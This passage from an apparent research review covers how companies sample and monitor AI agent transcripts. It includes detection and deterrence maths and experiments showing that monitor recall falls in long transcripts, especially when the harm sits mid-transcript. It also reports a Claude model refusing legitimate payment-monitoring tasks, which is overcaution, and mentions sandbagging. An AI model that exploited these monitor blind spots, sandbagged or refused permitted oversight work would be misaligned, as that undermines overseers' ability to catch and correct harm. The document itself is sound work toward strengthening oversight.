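A company can use a weighted sample to estimate the rate of harmful transcripts across the whole fleet if it knows each transcript's chance of selection. In the example, a harmful transcript from the risky group counts as about 2.5 such transcripts, and one from the rest counts as 200, so a single discovery in the second group can change the estimate greatly. If inspectors pick whatever looks suspicious, the chances of selection are unknown and the company cannot estimate a rate for the whole fleet.

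*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests several signs that a transcript deserves a closer look, including tool errors, hitting a length limit, and succeeding in suspiciously few steps, which may mean that the agent found an unintended shortcut. Another sign is that a model solves hard tasks but fails easier ones.

*Hodoscope* (2026) tests a method that needs no list of warning signs. It compares groups of agents and directs people to behaviour that is unusually common in one group. On three test sets, reviewers guided this way found a confirmed problem within the first four actions they examined. Uniform sampling required 6 to 23 times as much review. The gain depends on a suitable comparison group, since a fault that all groups share equally does not stand out.

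Risk cues matter most when failures are rare. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors question AI company staff about work produced largely by AI, to check whether anyone understands it. If staff would fail 25% of such audits, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail 5%, the same chance takes 90 audits. The proposal therefore allows auditors to follow risk cues, while selecting some cases at random or by stratified sampling to track trends.

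A company can review all of the most dangerous activity instead of sampling it. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors should examine every item for which they cannot justify accepting any sampling risk. Similarly, an AI company could review every transcript in which an agent could have done something irreversible, and sample the rest.

### Harm that comes in clusters

The formula 1 − (1 − *qr*)^*k* treats each harmful action as a separate chance of detection. But a company that samples whole transcripts reads either all the actions in a transcript or none of them. At a sampling rate of 25%, the formula gives a 95% chance of detecting at least one of 12 harmful actions. If all 12 are in one transcript, the chance is only 25%. If they are spread evenly across three transcripts, it is about 58%.

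The average number of actions caught is 2.7 in every case, but when the actions are clustered, the monitor usually catches none and occasionally catches almost all of them. The International Plant Protection Convention notes that clustering always lowers the chance of finding an infestation, but considers the effect small in most inspections. The effect can be large with agents, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may repeat the same mistake for hours. Sampling short sections from many transcripts spreads the reading more widely, but the monitor then doesn't see the context of each action.

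The monitor's errors can cluster too. Suppose its recall is 0.9 because it always detects nine kinds of harm out of ten and never detects the tenth. If all 12 harmful actions are of one randomly chosen kind, each in its own transcript, sampling 25% of transcripts gives an 87% chance of catching at least one, compared with 95% if the monitor's errors were independent. Repeating the action more times cannot raise the chance above 90%.

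### When the chance of an inspection deters

Sampling can also prevent harm if people know about it and fear the consequences. Suppose that someone gains *b* from breaking a rule if the inspector misses it and loses *c* if the inspector catches it. The expected return is

(1 − *qr*)*b* − *qrc*.

This is negative, and breaking the rule does not pay, when

*q* > *b*/(*r*(*b* + *c*)).

With a recall of 0.9, the inspector must check 56% of cases to deter violations if the penalty equals the gain from breaking the rules, 11% if it is nine times the gain, and 1.1% if it is 99 times the gain. If the penalty is less than a ninth of the gain, even checking every case does not deter violations. The required rate does not depend on how many people the inspector oversees or how often they break the rules, so with heavy penalties, checking a small share of cases can be effective in a population of any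 size.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives an equivalent condition for arms control, where a state weighs the benefit of secret weapons against the sanctions it would face. Avenhaus also shows how false alarms weaken deterrence, because those who obey the rules are sometimes penalized too.

Inspections cost money. In Avenhaus's model of ticket checks on public transport, they are therefore not worthwhile if every passenger pays, but passengers stop paying if nobody checks. The outcome is stable when inspectors check a fraction of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine, and some passengers still travel without a ticket. The rate of checks in Munich roughly matched this formula, but the city treasurer complained in 1997 that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because regular fare dodgers recognised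 the inspectors, so the checks were not truly random.

An inspector can do better by announcing a rate of checks and keeping to it, which Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, call leadership. If the rate is high enough, the people being inspected have no reason to break the rules. Without the commitment, the inspector would be tempted to save money by checking less once everybody complied. von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, extends the idea to a limited number of inspections over time. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the other side obeys the rules as long as inspections remain.

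*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) adds a choice of targets and penalty. Its example is a hospital that checks whether employees have looked at patients' records without permission. The hospital commits to a punishment and to a probability of auditing each record, and the employee then picks the most rewarding violation.

The best audit plan generally makes the tempting targets equally attractive and doesn't check the least tempting ones. Suppose an auditor can check one of three records, which are worth 10, 5 and 1 to a snooping employee, and the penalty for being caught is 2. To minimize the employee's best expected gain, the auditor checks the first record 63% of the time, the second 37%, and the third never. The employee can still expect to gain 2.4 by snooping on either of the first two, so this penalty is too small to deter snooping.

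A higher penalty also has a downside in this model, because harsh punishment creates a fearful workplace. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026), where the "agents" are people or firms making claims for benefits or loans, punishment has no downside for the auditor, so raising the penalty can only help.

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) tested whether audits deter tax evasion among more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authorities thoroughly audited a random half of them and left the others unaudited. The next year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. The earlier audits and the letters both increased the income that people reported themselves. Neither affected income reported by employers and other third parties, where evasion was already close to zero. The authorities could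 check those figures against every tax return, so random audits added little.

All of this assumes that whoever is being checked responds to the prospect of a penalty. Staff who direct AI agents may do so, and Bodkin and colleagues expect the possibility of an audit to make researchers take more care to understand their work. AI agents may or may not respond in the same way. When Claude Mythos Preview accidentally deleted jobs on a computing cluster, it had nothing to gain, and a threatened penalty would not have corrected the mistake. Developers can train a model on such cases only after catching them.

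Detection does not require that assumption, because *qr* is the same whatever caused the action. A company that reads 1.1% of transcripts may deter a person who faces a penalty 99 times the gain, but it will catch only about 1% of its agents' accidents.

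## Experiments: how well language models find facts in long texts

The formulas so far assume that a monitor's recall is the same however long the transcript is. In practice, recall may fall as transcripts grow. Every language model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it accepts in one call, and several current models accept a million. But a model may not use all those tokens equally well. Since 2023, researchers have been measuring how well models use long inputs.

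### Tests from 2023 to 2025

The simplest test is the needle in a haystack, which Gregory Kamradt published in 2023. The tester hides one sentence, the needle, in a long text, often a collection of Paul Graham's essays, and asks the model about that sentence. A typical needle gives a "magic number", and the question asks for that number in nearly the same words. The models that Hsieh, Sun and colleagues tested in *RULER* (2024) solved this task almost perfectly.

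Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, tested whether a fact's position in a text affects how well language models use it. They gave models a question and a stack of documents, only one of which held the answer, and varied that document's position. In a second task, models looked up one entry in a long list of paired codes. Accuracy varied with position for every model. According to *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), it was highest when the information was near the beginning or end and lowest when it was in the middle.

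Hsieh and colleagues then made the task harder. Their 13 tests include following a chain of assignments (X1 is 12345, X2 equals X1, X3 equals X2) scattered through a text, and naming the most common words in a long list. They tested 17 models on texts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, with 500 examples of each test at each length. The pass mark was the average score of an older model, Llama2-7B, at 4,000 tokens. All 17 models were advertised as handling at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half passed at that length. Only Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro passed at every length.

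In most of these tests, a model can find the needle by matching words in the question. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removed those matches. In one example, the needle is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question is which character has been to Helsinki, so the model has to know where the museum is. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of 13 models scored less than half as high as on short texts, and OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Small models still struggle with this test. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), the unmodified Qwen3-4B scores 30.6% at 4,000 tokens and 4.0% at 32,000.

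Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a report by a company that makes databases for AI applications, helped to popularise the term in its title. It tested 18 models on texts of eight lengths, up to each model's maximum. The researchers kept the needle and the question fixed and varied only the surrounding text, so the task didn't become harder in any other way. All the models became less accurate as the text grew longer, and accuracy fell faster when the needle resembled the question less. Unlike Liu and colleagues, the researchers tried the needle in 11 positions and found no notable effect. Models also did better when the surrounding sentences were in random order than when they formed coherent essays, which nobody has explained.

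In a more realistic test, Chroma asked models 306 questions about old chat histories. The models received either the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did significantly better with the short version. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the dates needed to answer the question were missing, although the full history it received contained them.

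### What causes the decline

One common explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which most current models decide how much each earlier token contributes to the next step. Each token gets a relevance score, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If one relevant token scores Δ higher than *n* − 1 equally irrelevant ones, its weight is

e^Δ / (e^Δ + *n* − 1).

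With Δ = 10, the relevant token has 96% of the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens and 2% in a text of a million. Its lead would have to grow by about 6.9 to restore the 96%. Real models combine many such calculations and may learn larger leads, so this dilution is still only a conjectured cause of their errors.

It can't be the only cause. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, placed up to 30,000 tokens of padding between a problem and the question about it. With essays as padding, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the material word for word in 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2% lower than without padding. Accuracy also fell when the padding was blank spaces, though by less. Finally, they excluded the padding from the attention calculation, so that it could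 not dilute the attention weights or distract the model. The only remaining change was the distance between problem and question.

With 30,000 excluded tokens, Llama's accuracy fell from 97% to 47% at adding three numbers from a list, and from 86% to 67% on school mathematics problems. Mistral-7B, the other model in this experiment, lost 34 points on the additions and 15 on the mathematics problems. Du and colleagues attribute the fall to training, which they suggest fits models to certain positions and distances. Their experiment rules out dilution and distraction as the cause of this fall, but does not test the training explanation directly. Larger commercial models lost less accuracy. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on the mathematics problems, 1 on the multiple-choice problems and none on the additions.

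The training explanation is plausible because many models learn first from texts of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, and developers then extend the window in stages to 128,000, as *RepoAudit* (2025) describes. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) tested the explanation directly by retraining a 7-billion-parameter model on questions whose answers lay in short segments of texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, so that any position could matter. The retrained model lost much less information in the middle. This is good evidence that training contributes to the position effect, at least in one small model. However, Hsieh and colleagues found that training on longer sequences did not always raise scores.

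The best-tested explanation is distractors, which are passages that resemble the answer but are wrong, such as advice from a professor when the question asks about advice from a classmate. In Chroma's experiments, one distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect grew as the text got longer. The effect varies between models. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) compares distractors with unrelated filler of similar length. Distractors in the same format as the right record lowered a Claude model's accuracy by 11 points. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 3 points, which could be chance, and it cited the right record even when it then gave the wrong answer.

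Recall also depends on a model's design. Linear models are cheaper to run on long texts because they compress what they have read into a memory of fixed size. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), linear models that matched ordinary ones on standard benchmarks recalled 72–98% of facts after 500 unrelated tokens and at most 73% after 2,000. Ordinary models recalled at least 99.5% after 500. A company that chose a linear model as a monitor to save money could therefore get worse recall on transcripts of a few pages, even if the model did as well as ordinary ones on standard benchmarks.

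### Current models and longer tasks

The best models of 2026 can work with far longer texts. The GraphWalks test fills the context window with a list of links between randomly named points. The model must find the points that link directly to a given point or, in a harder version, search outward from a starting point, link by link. The score, F1, is lower when the model misses points or includes wrong ones. Agentpedia, a website about AI models, gives the results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, released in June. On the harder version, Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1.

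On the direct-link version, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens, so it can look up facts in a text of that length almost without error. Its lower score on the harder version must come partly from the searching that version requires. Chroma similarly criticizes GraphWalks because a longer list also means a larger network to search, so the scores reflect both the length of the text and the difficulty of the search.

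A long history still seems to make agents slightly less accurate. *You don't need long context* (2026) compares agents that keep their full history with agents whose software condenses it when it reaches a set limit. On one set of long tasks, GPT 5.6 Sol did as well or better with condensing at every limit, gaining up to 4.4 points. Claude Opus 4.5 gained up to 4.8 points and lost accuracy only at the tightest limit, 16,000 tokens, by 1.2 points.

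In long searches, models can give up before finding the answer, a failure that needle tests don't show. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four large open models on questions that require many rounds of searching and reading. Well before filling their context windows of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens, the models often gave up or offered a wrong answer while admitting they were unsure. GLM-4.7 ended 58% of its attempts this way on BrowseComp, a set of hard web searches, and 26% and 17% on two other sets.

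Hard questions produce both long searches and failures, so a link between search length and failure could be misleading. Xia and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that a model usually answered correctly, and found that its failures on these were often of the same kind. They also had another model label each step as progress or struggle. Longer searches and those with more struggle were both more likely to end inconclusively, and each pattern held when the other factor was similar. Telling GLM-4.7 to continue lowered its rate on BrowseComp only from 58.2% to 57.8%.

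Code auditing is closer to a monitor's work. In *How Agent Skills Fail under Long Contexts* (2026), an agent running GPT-5.4-mini audited code by following a written procedure, and its report had to pass all 24 checks. The report passed in 8 of 10 runs with about 11,000 characters of context, but in 3 of 10 with about 299,000 characters (perhaps 75,000 tokens), whether or not the added text was relevant to the task. The agent still met more than 92% of the requirements in the long runs, but a few omissions were enough to fail the whole report.

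Ten runs per condition are too few to be confident about the difference. If length had no effect, a gap at least this large would still appear about 7% of the time. On a second task, the agent passed every run at both lengths. The study therefore found no universal length at which audits begin to fail, and a company can't use a result on one task to set a safe transcript length for all its monitors.

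### Length or number of steps

A longer record usually requires more reasoning as well as more reading. *WitnessGym* (2026) measures how often coding agents can write a test that exposes a known type of bug. An agent using GPT-5.4 succeeded in 80% of cases when the relevant chain of program execution was short and in 52% when it was long. A longer chain also has more intermediate states to reconstruct, so length alone may not explain the lower success rate.

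Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to separate the two. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, a task of *H* dependent steps succeeds with probability *p*^*H*. In one task, agents followed a chain of links, each visible only after the previous one. Seven of nine models were perfect at two steps, but at 16 steps the best model succeeded in only 33% of attempts.

Mittal compared steps with length on three other tasks, such as tracking account balances through a series of operations. Models received the same operations in three conditions. The last column of the table converts the published slopes into changes in the odds of success, meaning successes per failure.

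| Condition | What the model receives | Change in odds when the number of steps doubles |
|---|---|---:|
| Natural | One instruction per turn, with the full history | −36% |
| Compressed | One instruction per turn, with a carried-over state and only recent history | −50% |
| Padded | All instructions in a single turn | −33% |

Models did best in the natural condition at every number of steps. Shortening the history made the decline steeper, the opposite of what one would expect if length were the main problem. In the padded condition, models started lower but declined at about the same rate as in the natural one, so the back-and-forth of many turns does not seem to be the cause either. Mittal concludes that the number of dependent steps, not context length, causes the decline.

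The first half of that conclusion has better support than the second. The compressed condition also removed some of the model's own earlier work, and losing useful notes could hide any benefit of a shorter text. The padded condition, despite its name, added no filler. No condition added irrelevant text while keeping the steps constant. Du and colleagues did this and found that accuracy fell. The tasks had at most 32 steps, and most of the models were small or old. The simple formula also fits loosely. Mittal's average *p* of 0.61 would give 2% success at eight steps, but the paper projects 42%.

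Both effects can therefore occur. A monitor looking for one obviously destructive command needs few steps of reasoning, and the length of the text is the main obstacle. A monitor that has to work out whether a command was authorised may need to track permissions, file changes and earlier results through the whole session.

### How monitoring differs from finding a known fact

In a retrieval test, the question identifies the fact to look for, but a monitor gets a general instruction to report harmful actions, which may share no words with a command that switches off a security check. The results of Modarressi and colleagues and Chroma suggest that accuracy falls faster with length when there is no such overlap in wording. The harm may also be an omission, such as an agent's failure to request an approval. Chroma cites AbsenceBench, a test in which models have to notice that a passage is missing,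 and their accuracy also falls as the text grows.

A standard haystack test always contains a needle, so a model loses nothing by always giving an answer. Most transcripts contain no harm, and a retrieval score doesn't measure how often a monitor would raise a false alarm. When unsure, GPT models in Chroma's distractor tests often gave confident wrong answers, while Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer. In a monitor, confident wrong answers would produce false alarms, and failing to find an answer would produce misses. A monitor that gave up early, as the search agents did, might report that it found nothing, and its report would look the same as one on a harmless transcript.

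The evidence may also be spread out. A user may forbid changes to a live system in the first hour, and the agent may make one in the fourth, with a command that looks routine by itself. If detecting a violation requires three pieces of evidence and a monitor finds each with a probability of 90%, independently, it finds all three only 73% of the time.

In other respects a monitor's task is easier. The monitor only has to flag suspicious behaviour, not give an exact answer, and a harmful action may stand out from everything around it. When Chroma hid sentences in Paul Graham's essays, models found those about research papers more easily than those on the essays' own themes, but the topic made almost no difference when Chroma hid the sentences in research papers instead. An agent that copies passwords while formatting a spreadsheet may therefore be easier to catch than one that makes a single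 unauthorised edit among hundreds of authorised ones.

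## Experiments: monitors reading long agent transcripts

In *Classifier Context Rot* (May 2026), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Martin and Roger directly measured how many harmful actions monitors miss in long transcripts, which good scores on retrieval tests do not show. They note that coding agents' transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier tests of monitors rarely used transcripts longer than 100,000.

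### Surrounding a harmful action with harmless work

Martin and Roger made their test transcripts in two ways. In the insertion test, they took a real, harmless session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and added a harmful command to one of the commands the agent had run. The added command either sent some of the user's data to an outside server or downloaded a script and ran it. Both are obvious violations once noticed, so the main difficulty is finding them in the transcript.

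The padding test starts from a transcript in MonitorBench, an existing test for monitors, in which an agent does something subtler: it switches off a firewall. Martin and Roger added harmless Claude Code sessions either before the transcript or both before and after it. The harmful action and the monitor's instructions stay the same as the transcript grows, so a fall in recall must come from the added text.

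The monitors were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each run with several amounts of reasoning. Their instructions resembled the ones Anthropic uses for offline monitoring. The instructions listed kinds of harm, such as sabotage, deception and weakened security, and described legitimate activities to ignore. The monitors had to answer true or false. Martin and Roger adjusted the wording for each model until it flagged fewer than 2% of harmless transcripts.

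The monitors missed the harmful action 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 harmless tokens preceded the MonitorBench transcript as when they read the transcript alone. In the insertion test, all three monitors also did much worse on long transcripts than on short ones, and none caught every harmful command in the long ones.

The 2- to 30-fold increases are hard to interpret without the monitors' miss rates before the padding. Since a miss rate cannot exceed 100%, a monitor whose misses rose thirtyfold must have missed at most about 3% of harmful actions before the padding. If a monitor already missed 40%, its miss rate could rise at most 2.5-fold. The largest increase may therefore belong to the monitor that was best on short transcripts, and the increases do not show which monitor is best on long ones.

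Monitors did worst when the harmful action was in the middle of the transcript. When 500,000 harmless tokens came before the MonitorBench transcript and 100,000 came after it, detection fell to 5% for a model without extended thinking (written reasoning before the answer). Opus 4.6 with extended thinking also lost recall, but far less. Liu and colleagues had seen the same weakness in retrieval tests, though Chroma had not.

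The monitors could recognise the inserted commands, since they identified one when the transcript ended immediately after it. Martin and Roger therefore also tried reminders and repeated checks. More reasoning also usually raised recall, but GPT-5.4 gained nothing from a larger reasoning budget when the padding came before the MonitorBench transcript, and Opus 4.6 did not use its extra budget.

These experiments cover only a few kinds of harm, and each harmful action takes up a short section of the transcript. The harmless text came from an author's coding sessions, which probably vary less than transcripts from a company's whole fleet of agents.

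A larger gap is that Martin and Roger did not measure the false positive rate precisely, so they trust their comparisons of one monitor across transcript lengths more than their comparisons between monitors. But even for a single monitor, lower recall can have two causes. Suppose that in the normal model a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions in short transcripts, with 2% false positives, but only 40% in long ones. Its threshold for flagging may be higher in long transcripts, with *d′* still at 3.3 and a false positive rate of about 0.02%. Or it may distinguish harmful from harmless transcripts less well, with false positives still at 2% and *d′* down to 1.8.

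In the first case, the company can recover most of the loss by making the monitor flag more readily, but in the second it would have to accept many more false alarms to do so. Running the monitor on about 150 harmless full-length transcripts would help tell the cases apart, because a monitor that still flagged 2% of such transcripts would have only a 5% chance of flagging none of the 150.

### Suspicion of harmless transcripts

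In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) also measured scores on harmless transcripts. They tested seven Claude models, from the 3.5 to the 4.5 generation, on transcripts in which an agent reads a user's email to work out what she owes her friends and then pays them. The violations were paying a misspelled address, paying the wrong person, breaking a limit across several payments, and spending from a budget the user had ruled out. Each harmful transcript had a harmless counterpart that differed only in the violation.

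Yang and colleagues had monitors rate suspicion from 1 to 5, then subtracted the average score of the harmless transcripts from that of the harmful ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this difference shrank as transcripts grew longer and was close to zero above 50,000 tokens. Beyond 30,000 tokens, monitors could give harmless transcripts higher scores than harmful ones. Changing the threshold cannot fix a monitor whose scores no longer distinguish harmful transcripts from harmless ones.

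This happened at about a sixteenth of the length that Martin and Roger used. The payment task may be harder because the monitor has to connect each payment with the instruction it violates. The results for Sonnet 4.5 only partly fit this explanation. Its scores fell most for misspelled addresses and split payments. For payments to the wrong person and spending from a forbidden budget, it distinguished harmful from harmless transcripts poorly at every length.

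The longer transcripts also contained a different mix of actions, which could itself make a monitor suspicious. Yang and colleagues lengthened most transcripts by inserting extra email and file searches. In transcripts above 50,000 tokens, these searches made up more than half of the text for three of the four violations. For the fourth, split payments, the mix hardly changed, and Sonnet 4.5 still lost its ability to tell the transcripts apart. But the extra searches made up only 6–10% of the text in those transcripts, so the longer ones probably came from longer original tasks.

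Claude Haiku 4.5 failed as a monitor for a reason unrelated to transcript length. It refused to score any of the split-payment transcripts shorter than 40,000 tokens, and it refused at least 80% of the longer ones. According to Yang and colleagues, it often treated the request to evaluate these payments as a request to help with money laundering. A company that counted refusals as "no flag" would record all the refused transcripts as harmless.

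### How soon a monitor flags harm

A blocking monitor has to recognise harm early. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) measured this in *StepShield*, using transcripts that GPT-4o and Claude 3 wrote from 127 patterns of real incidents. Each harmful transcript is labelled with the step where the harm begins. The early intervention rate is the share of detected harmful transcripts in which the monitor's first flag comes at that step or within the next three. A flag before the harm begins earns no credit. The rate excludes missed transcripts, so a monitor with low recall can still score high.

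| Length of transcript | Language-model judge | Fixed text patterns |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3–8 steps | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| 9–14 steps | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| 15–20 steps | 0.47 | 0.18 |

Felicia and colleagues conclude that longer transcripts are harder for every method. But their long transcripts have only 15 to 20 steps, and the scoring explains part of the decline. The scoring window always covers four steps, which is most of a short transcript and a small part of a long one. If harm can begin anywhere from the second step to the second-to-last, a monitor that flags one step at random lands in the window 54% of the time in a 6-step transcript but only 21% of the time in an 18-step one, a larger drop than the judge's.

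A longer transcript also gives the monitor more harmless steps to flag by mistake before the harm begins. That matters here because the judge had a false positive rate of 36.4% on these transcripts. Its early intervention rate was 0.68 when harm began in the first quarter of the transcript, 0.59 in the middle half and 0.49 in the last quarter. Premature flags would produce this kind of steady decline, which differs from the weakness in the middle that Martin and Roger found.

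Felicia and colleagues also varied how much history the judge saw. It scored 0.52 with only the current step, 0.59 with the five preceding steps, and 0.55 with the full history. They attribute the drop with the full history to irrelevant early steps. Recall also fell, but less, from 62% with five steps to 60% with the full history. These differences are small, and if the two conditions were independent samples, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.04 in the score about a quarter of the time. A judge that sees only five steps also cannot know about an instruction the user gave twenty steps earlier, though this problem rarely arises in transcripts this short.

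The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, cost about 30 cents per 1,000 steps. A cascade cut this to about 8 cents by first checking each step against 847 fixed text patterns and sending the judge only the 26% of steps that the patterns didn't classify with high confidence. The saving stayed between 73% and 75% as the base rate varied from 1% to 20%.

On a separate set of 216 transcripts, with incident patterns not used in development, the judge alone had a recall of 95%, a false positive rate of 5.6% and an early intervention rate of 0.89. The cascade's figures were 76%, 44% and 0.40. Multiplying recall by the early intervention rate gives the share of all harmful transcripts caught in time, which was 85% for the judge and 30% for the cascade. The cascade cost about three-quarters less but lost nearly two-thirds of the timely detections, mainly because its text patterns often matched harmless steps before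 any harm occurred. A more expensive judge helped little, as Claude Opus 4 cost 50 times as much as GPT-4.1-mini and caught 86% in time.

The judge's recall was 62% on the set used for the length comparison and 95% on the other. Felicia and colleagues say the first set's harmless transcripts were unusually difficult for the judge. They expect the direction of each effect to hold on both sets, but the figures for each length do not show how well a well-tuned monitor would perform.

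### Harm that leaves no trace in the transcript

Suppose a customer asks an online assistant for the delivery address on file, and the assistant gives one. If the address belongs to another customer, the assistant has leaked private data, but the transcript may look exactly like one with a correct answer. A monitor could read the whole transcript without error and still have no way to tell whether the address was the right one.

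Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives this limit a precise form. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the harmful transcripts that a monitor flags and the harmless ones that it passes, so guessing gives 50%. Let *A* be the set of transcripts that the monitor passes, and let *P*₀(*A*) and *P*₁(*A*) be the chances that a harmless run and a harmful run produce a transcript in that set. Then

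balanced accuracy = ½[*P*₀(*A*) + 1 − *P*₁(*A*)] = ½ + ½[*P*₀(*A*) − *P*₁(*A*)].

The total variation distance, or TV, is the largest value that *P*₀(*A*) − *P*₁(*A*) can take for any set *A*. A monitor that sees one transcript therefore cannot exceed an accuracy of ½ + ½TV. This ceiling is 50% if harmless and harmful runs produce each transcript equally often (TV = 0), and 100% if no transcript could come from both kinds of run (TV = 1).

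Xu built test cases in which TV is exactly 0. A program picks two values at random from a pool of four equally plausible ones, and a coin toss decides which of the two belongs to the customer. The value the assistant states is therefore equally likely to be any of the four, whether or not it is a leak. Xu lengthened the sessions by surrounding the answer with tool calls and results unrelated to the leak. The monitors' average balanced accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% from 2 turns to 64, because the transcript contained no evidence of a leak for the extra length to obscure.

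To detect such a leak, someone has to rerun the same request with the other customer's data changed and check whether the answer changes. Monitors that received both runs and an explicit rule for comparing them averaged 90.0% on short sessions. Monitors that Xu told to imagine the second run averaged 50.4%. A real second run costs roughly as much as the first, and it is possible only if the company can recreate the original conditions.

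The company also has to decide what to compare. In another of Xu's tests, some leaks appeared in a remark alongside the requested answer. Monitors that compared only the answer caught 1.4% of those leaks and flagged 0.9% of harmless sessions. Monitors that treated any difference as a sign of a leak caught 90.4% but flagged 75.7% of harmless sessions, because an assistant rarely words an answer the same way twice.

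Length did matter for monitors that had both runs and the comparison rule. Of seven models, Mistral Small 24B and Qwen 2.5 72B lost up to 39 points between 2 and 64 turns, ending barely above chance. The other five stayed level or improved by up to 9 points. The average declined smoothly, but no individual model did. If two models had each lost 39 points and five had lost none, the average would have fallen by 11 points, which would greatly overstate the loss for five monitors and greatly understate it for the other two. All seven did well enough on short sessions that those results didn't indicate which two would fail on long ones.

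Poor instructions can also cause misses that look like a limit of the monitor. A 20-line program caught every case in which the leaked value was obviously the wrong kind, such as a blood group in place of an address. In sessions only two lines long, nine language models given a general instruction to look for privacy problems caught an average of 60.9%. Adding one sentence that said to check whether the value suited the question raised the average of seven models from 58.9% to 83.8%. A company that finds misses in long transcripts should therefore first check whether the same monitor catches the same actions in short ones.

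### Whether the results fit one curve

The experiments don't provide a curve of recall at every transcript length, which would help an engineer plan a fleet of agents. This is partly because they measure different things and partly because other conditions change along with length.

| Experiment | Range of lengths | What else changes with length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin and Roger, padding test | Up to 800,000 added tokens | Unrelated work appears beside the harmful session | Misses become 2 to 30 times as frequent |
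| Yang and colleagues | Under 10,000 to over 50,000 tokens | The mix of actions or the length of the original task | Sonnet 4.5's scores stop separating harmful from harmless |
| Felicia and colleagues | 3 to 20 steps | The scoring window's share of the transcript, and the chances of a premature flag | Early intervention rate falls from 0.71 to 0.47 |
| Xu, two runs and a rule | 2 to 64 turns | Only unrelated turns | Two of seven models lose up to 39 points, five hold or improve |

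Martin and Roger's padding test and Xu's comparison come closest to varying length alone. In both, the information needed for a verdict is still there, and a reader who recognised the added material could skip it and judge as well as before. The lost accuracy is therefore a weakness of the monitors, not a ceiling like the one Xu derived for single transcripts. All of Martin and Roger's monitors missed more when the transcripts grew, but most of Xu's did not. Xu's monitors had a much easier job, since the rule specified exactly which value to compare, and even 64 turns is short compared with 800,000 tokens.

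The way a monitor processes the transcript also affects how quickly its performance falls as the transcript grows. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared small trained detectors on LongSafety, a set of long conversations. A detector that updated its notes at each step fell from a safety rate of 78% on the shortest texts to 55% as the context grew. A detector that compressed the whole record at once, and then read the original beside the compressed version, fell only from 79% to 76%.

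Harm spread over many steps may follow a different pattern. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* includes 582 transcripts in which harmless requests separate the parts of a harmful task, a case that Martin and Roger left for future work. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag comes between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the task. All the monitors did poorly on this measure when users had divided a harmful task into several requests, although some did well when scored only on whether they flagged the transcript. The benchmark does not vary length independently, so it cannot show how much of this difficulty is due to transcript length.

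Martin and Roger tested the three newest monitors in these experiments, and models such as Claude Mythos 5 have since done better on long texts. Newer monitors therefore probably miss fewer obvious commands in long transcripts, but Martin and Roger's results with reasoning show that improvement on one kind of test does not always carry over to another. Repeating the padding test on a new model requires little more than the original transcripts and some harmless sessions.

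A company could do the same with its own transcripts, and it should weight the results by where harm is likely to occur. Suppose that 90% of a fleet's transcripts have 50,000 tokens and 10% have 800,000, and that the monitor's recall is 90% on the short ones and 45% on the long ones. Averaged over transcripts, recall is 85.5%. But the long transcripts contain 64% of the tokens. If harmful actions are equally likely at every token, 64% of them are in the long transcripts, and the monitor catches only about 61% of all harmful actions.

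## Experiments: splitting, reminding and summarising

A monitor that misses a command in the middle of an 800,000-token transcript may still detect it in a short extract. Most remedies for long transcripts rely on this, either by shortening what the monitor reads at one time or by reminding it of its task at intervals.

### Splitting the transcript

In chunked monitoring, software cuts the transcript into pieces and the monitor scores each one separately. The transcript's overall score is usually the highest of these, so one suspicious piece is enough to flag the whole transcript.

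METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, built MALT, a dataset of agent transcripts, to check whether its monitors were reliable. People reviewed the transcripts and labelled behaviour that would distort a test's results, such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

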